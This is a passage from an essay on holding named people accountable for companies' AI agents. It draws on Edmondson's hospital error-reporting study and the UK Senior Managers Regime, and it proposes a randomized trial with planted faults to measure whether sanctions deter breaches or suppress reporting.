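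Accountable people may also pass a problem to somebody else instead of acting on it. Pinsent Masons' *Six months on, Senior Managers Regime has increased interest in individual accountability* (2016) reported that, six months after the SM&CR began, many bank employees were raising concerns with their superiors defensively. A warning is useful if the superior can act at once, but it helps much less if the superior is in a meeting while an agent averages four actions a minute. The person on duty therefore needs permission to stop the agent before telling anyone.

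### Who reports mistakes

Amy Edmondson, who studies organizations, expected better-led hospital teams to make fewer drug errors. For her study *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), trained investigators spent six months recording drug errors in eight units at two teaching hospitals. They reviewed patients' charts daily, visited the units and collected confidential reports. Edmondson also sent a survey to 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists, of whom 159 replied.

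Detected errors ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days and were more frequent in hospital units with better-rated leaders. The correlation between the detected error rate and how well the nurse manager coached staff was 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect match. Good coaching seems unlikely to cause mistakes, and Edmondson suggested that staff in those units were more willing to report them.

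Two further results support that explanation. Coaching had a correlation of 0.79 with errors known only from voluntary reports, but its correlation with errors that also turned up in patients' charts was 0.31 and not statistically significant. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes. With one exception, the ranking closely matched the error rates. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had harmed a patient said the manager had made her feel "on trial".

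Eight units is a very small sample, and the direct survey measure of willingness to report was not significantly related to the error rate. Edmondson also acknowledged that she could not separate the errors people made from the errors they disclosed, so the open units may have made more mistakes or fewer.

A company that counts breaches by its agents has the same difficulty. Suppose its agents commit 20 breaches a quarter and staff report half of them. The company announces tough sanctions for owners, and staff then report only 20% of breaches. Reported breaches fall from ten to four, and executives may think the sanctions worked, although the agents still commit 20 a quarter.

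Logs reduce this problem, because an owner cannot hide a payment that the bank has recorded. But a log may not show that the warehouse had rejected the goods, or that a manager had said to ignore the limit that week. Edmondson's result applies best to breaches like these, which the company can discover only if somebody speaks up.

The nineteenth-century bankers seem to show the opposite, since those with less to lose were slower to recognize losses. The two findings are compatible if people compare the consequences of owning up with those of being found out. Suppose an owner knows about a breach that the company has a 20% chance of discovering, and would impose a £100,000 sanction for if it did. Staying silent has an expected cost of £20,000, so the owner will report the breach only if reporting costs them less.

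The company could promise that a prompt report will never cost an owner more than £15,000. Owners would then report every breach, but they would have little incentive to prevent one. A test that cuts the chance of a breach from 10% to 4% would be worth only £900 to them. If better logs raised the chance of discovery to 90%, the company could set the sanction for a reported breach at £80,000 and still expect honest reports. The same test would then be worth £4,800. Good detection makes it much easier to encourage owners both to report breaches and to prevent them, and companies can usually record an agent's actions more completely than a nurse's.

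### Learning from what people report

An honest report can prevent many more breaches with agents, because the company can apply one fix to all of them. In an invented example, a company runs thirty payments agents for different departments, each with a 10% chance of a serious breach this year, which makes three breaches on average. If every owner runs the £2,500 test, the average falls to 1.2. If one owner instead reports a near miss, and the company responds with a block on all thirty agents that cuts each one's chance to 2%, the average falls to 0.6. A company might therefore accept a milder sanction in return for earlier reports.

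Edmondson noted that the teams that most need to improve may be the least likely to reveal the mistakes they could learn from. A company that investigates only the teams with the most reported breaches will then spend its time on teams that report openly and miss those that are afraid to.

A conduct record that follows people to their next job can also discourage candour. Under the SM&CR, a bank that hires a senior manager must ask previous employers for a reference about their conduct. The PRA heard that firms were nervous about hiring anyone with an adverse comment, and wondered whether some were using references in an unnecessarily punitive way. Hickman and Brener's interviewees said the risk of being sued led some employers to write vague references. A company that keeps a file on each agent's owner could record the cause of a breach separately from any sanction, since other teams need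 to know only the cause.

Firms told the PRA that accountability had improved some of the routines they use to retain knowledge, such as handovers between senior staff. With a better handover, the finance manager would have learned in their first week that the payments agent had already exceeded its limit 14 times.

### A trial inside a company

A large company could find out much more than these studies can, because it can decide by lottery which of its teams work under which arrangement. The lottery should assign whole teams, since colleagues talk and one person may own several agents. All the teams would keep the same payment blocks and logs, and the same hours for review. The company could divide them into three groups:

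1. The team shares responsibility for its agents.
2. One named person has the authority and budget to change or stop each agent, but faces no special consequences after a breach.
3. One named person has the same authority and budget, must explain any breach to a panel from outside the team, and may lose part of a bonus.

The second group matters because having a clear job may be enough to make breaches rarer. Naming a safety lead improved the results of teams of AI agents without any penalty. If the third group did no better than the second, the company would have little reason to threaten anyone. The company could also promise half of the teams in each group leniency for breaches they report within a day.

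Counting the breaches that staff report would repeat the difficulty in Edmondson's study. The company should therefore plant a known number of faults and have the payment system intercept the planted payments before any money leaves the bank. Staff should know that some faults are planted and that nobody will lose pay over those, but not which ones they are.

| Effect | What the company would measure |
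|---|---|
| Care before launch | The share of planted set-up faults that the team finds, and how many unnecessary permissions it removes |
| Speed of stopping | Minutes from a planted warning to a pause, along with the number of mistaken pauses |
| Honest reporting | The share of planted breaches that the team reports before the month-end check |
| Learning | Whether a fault that one team reported still gets past other teams three months later |

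The trial would need to be much larger to detect a fall in breaches than to detect a rise in hiding. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in breaches from 10% to 4%, at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need about 280 agent launches in each of the two groups. Detecting a fall in reporting from 50% to 20% would take only about 36 planted breaches in each group. Both numbers would be higher in practice, because launches by the same team tend to turn out alike. Only companies with many hundreds of agents could measure the effect on breaches by themselves, but a much smaller company could learn within a few months whether its sanctions were making people keep quiet.
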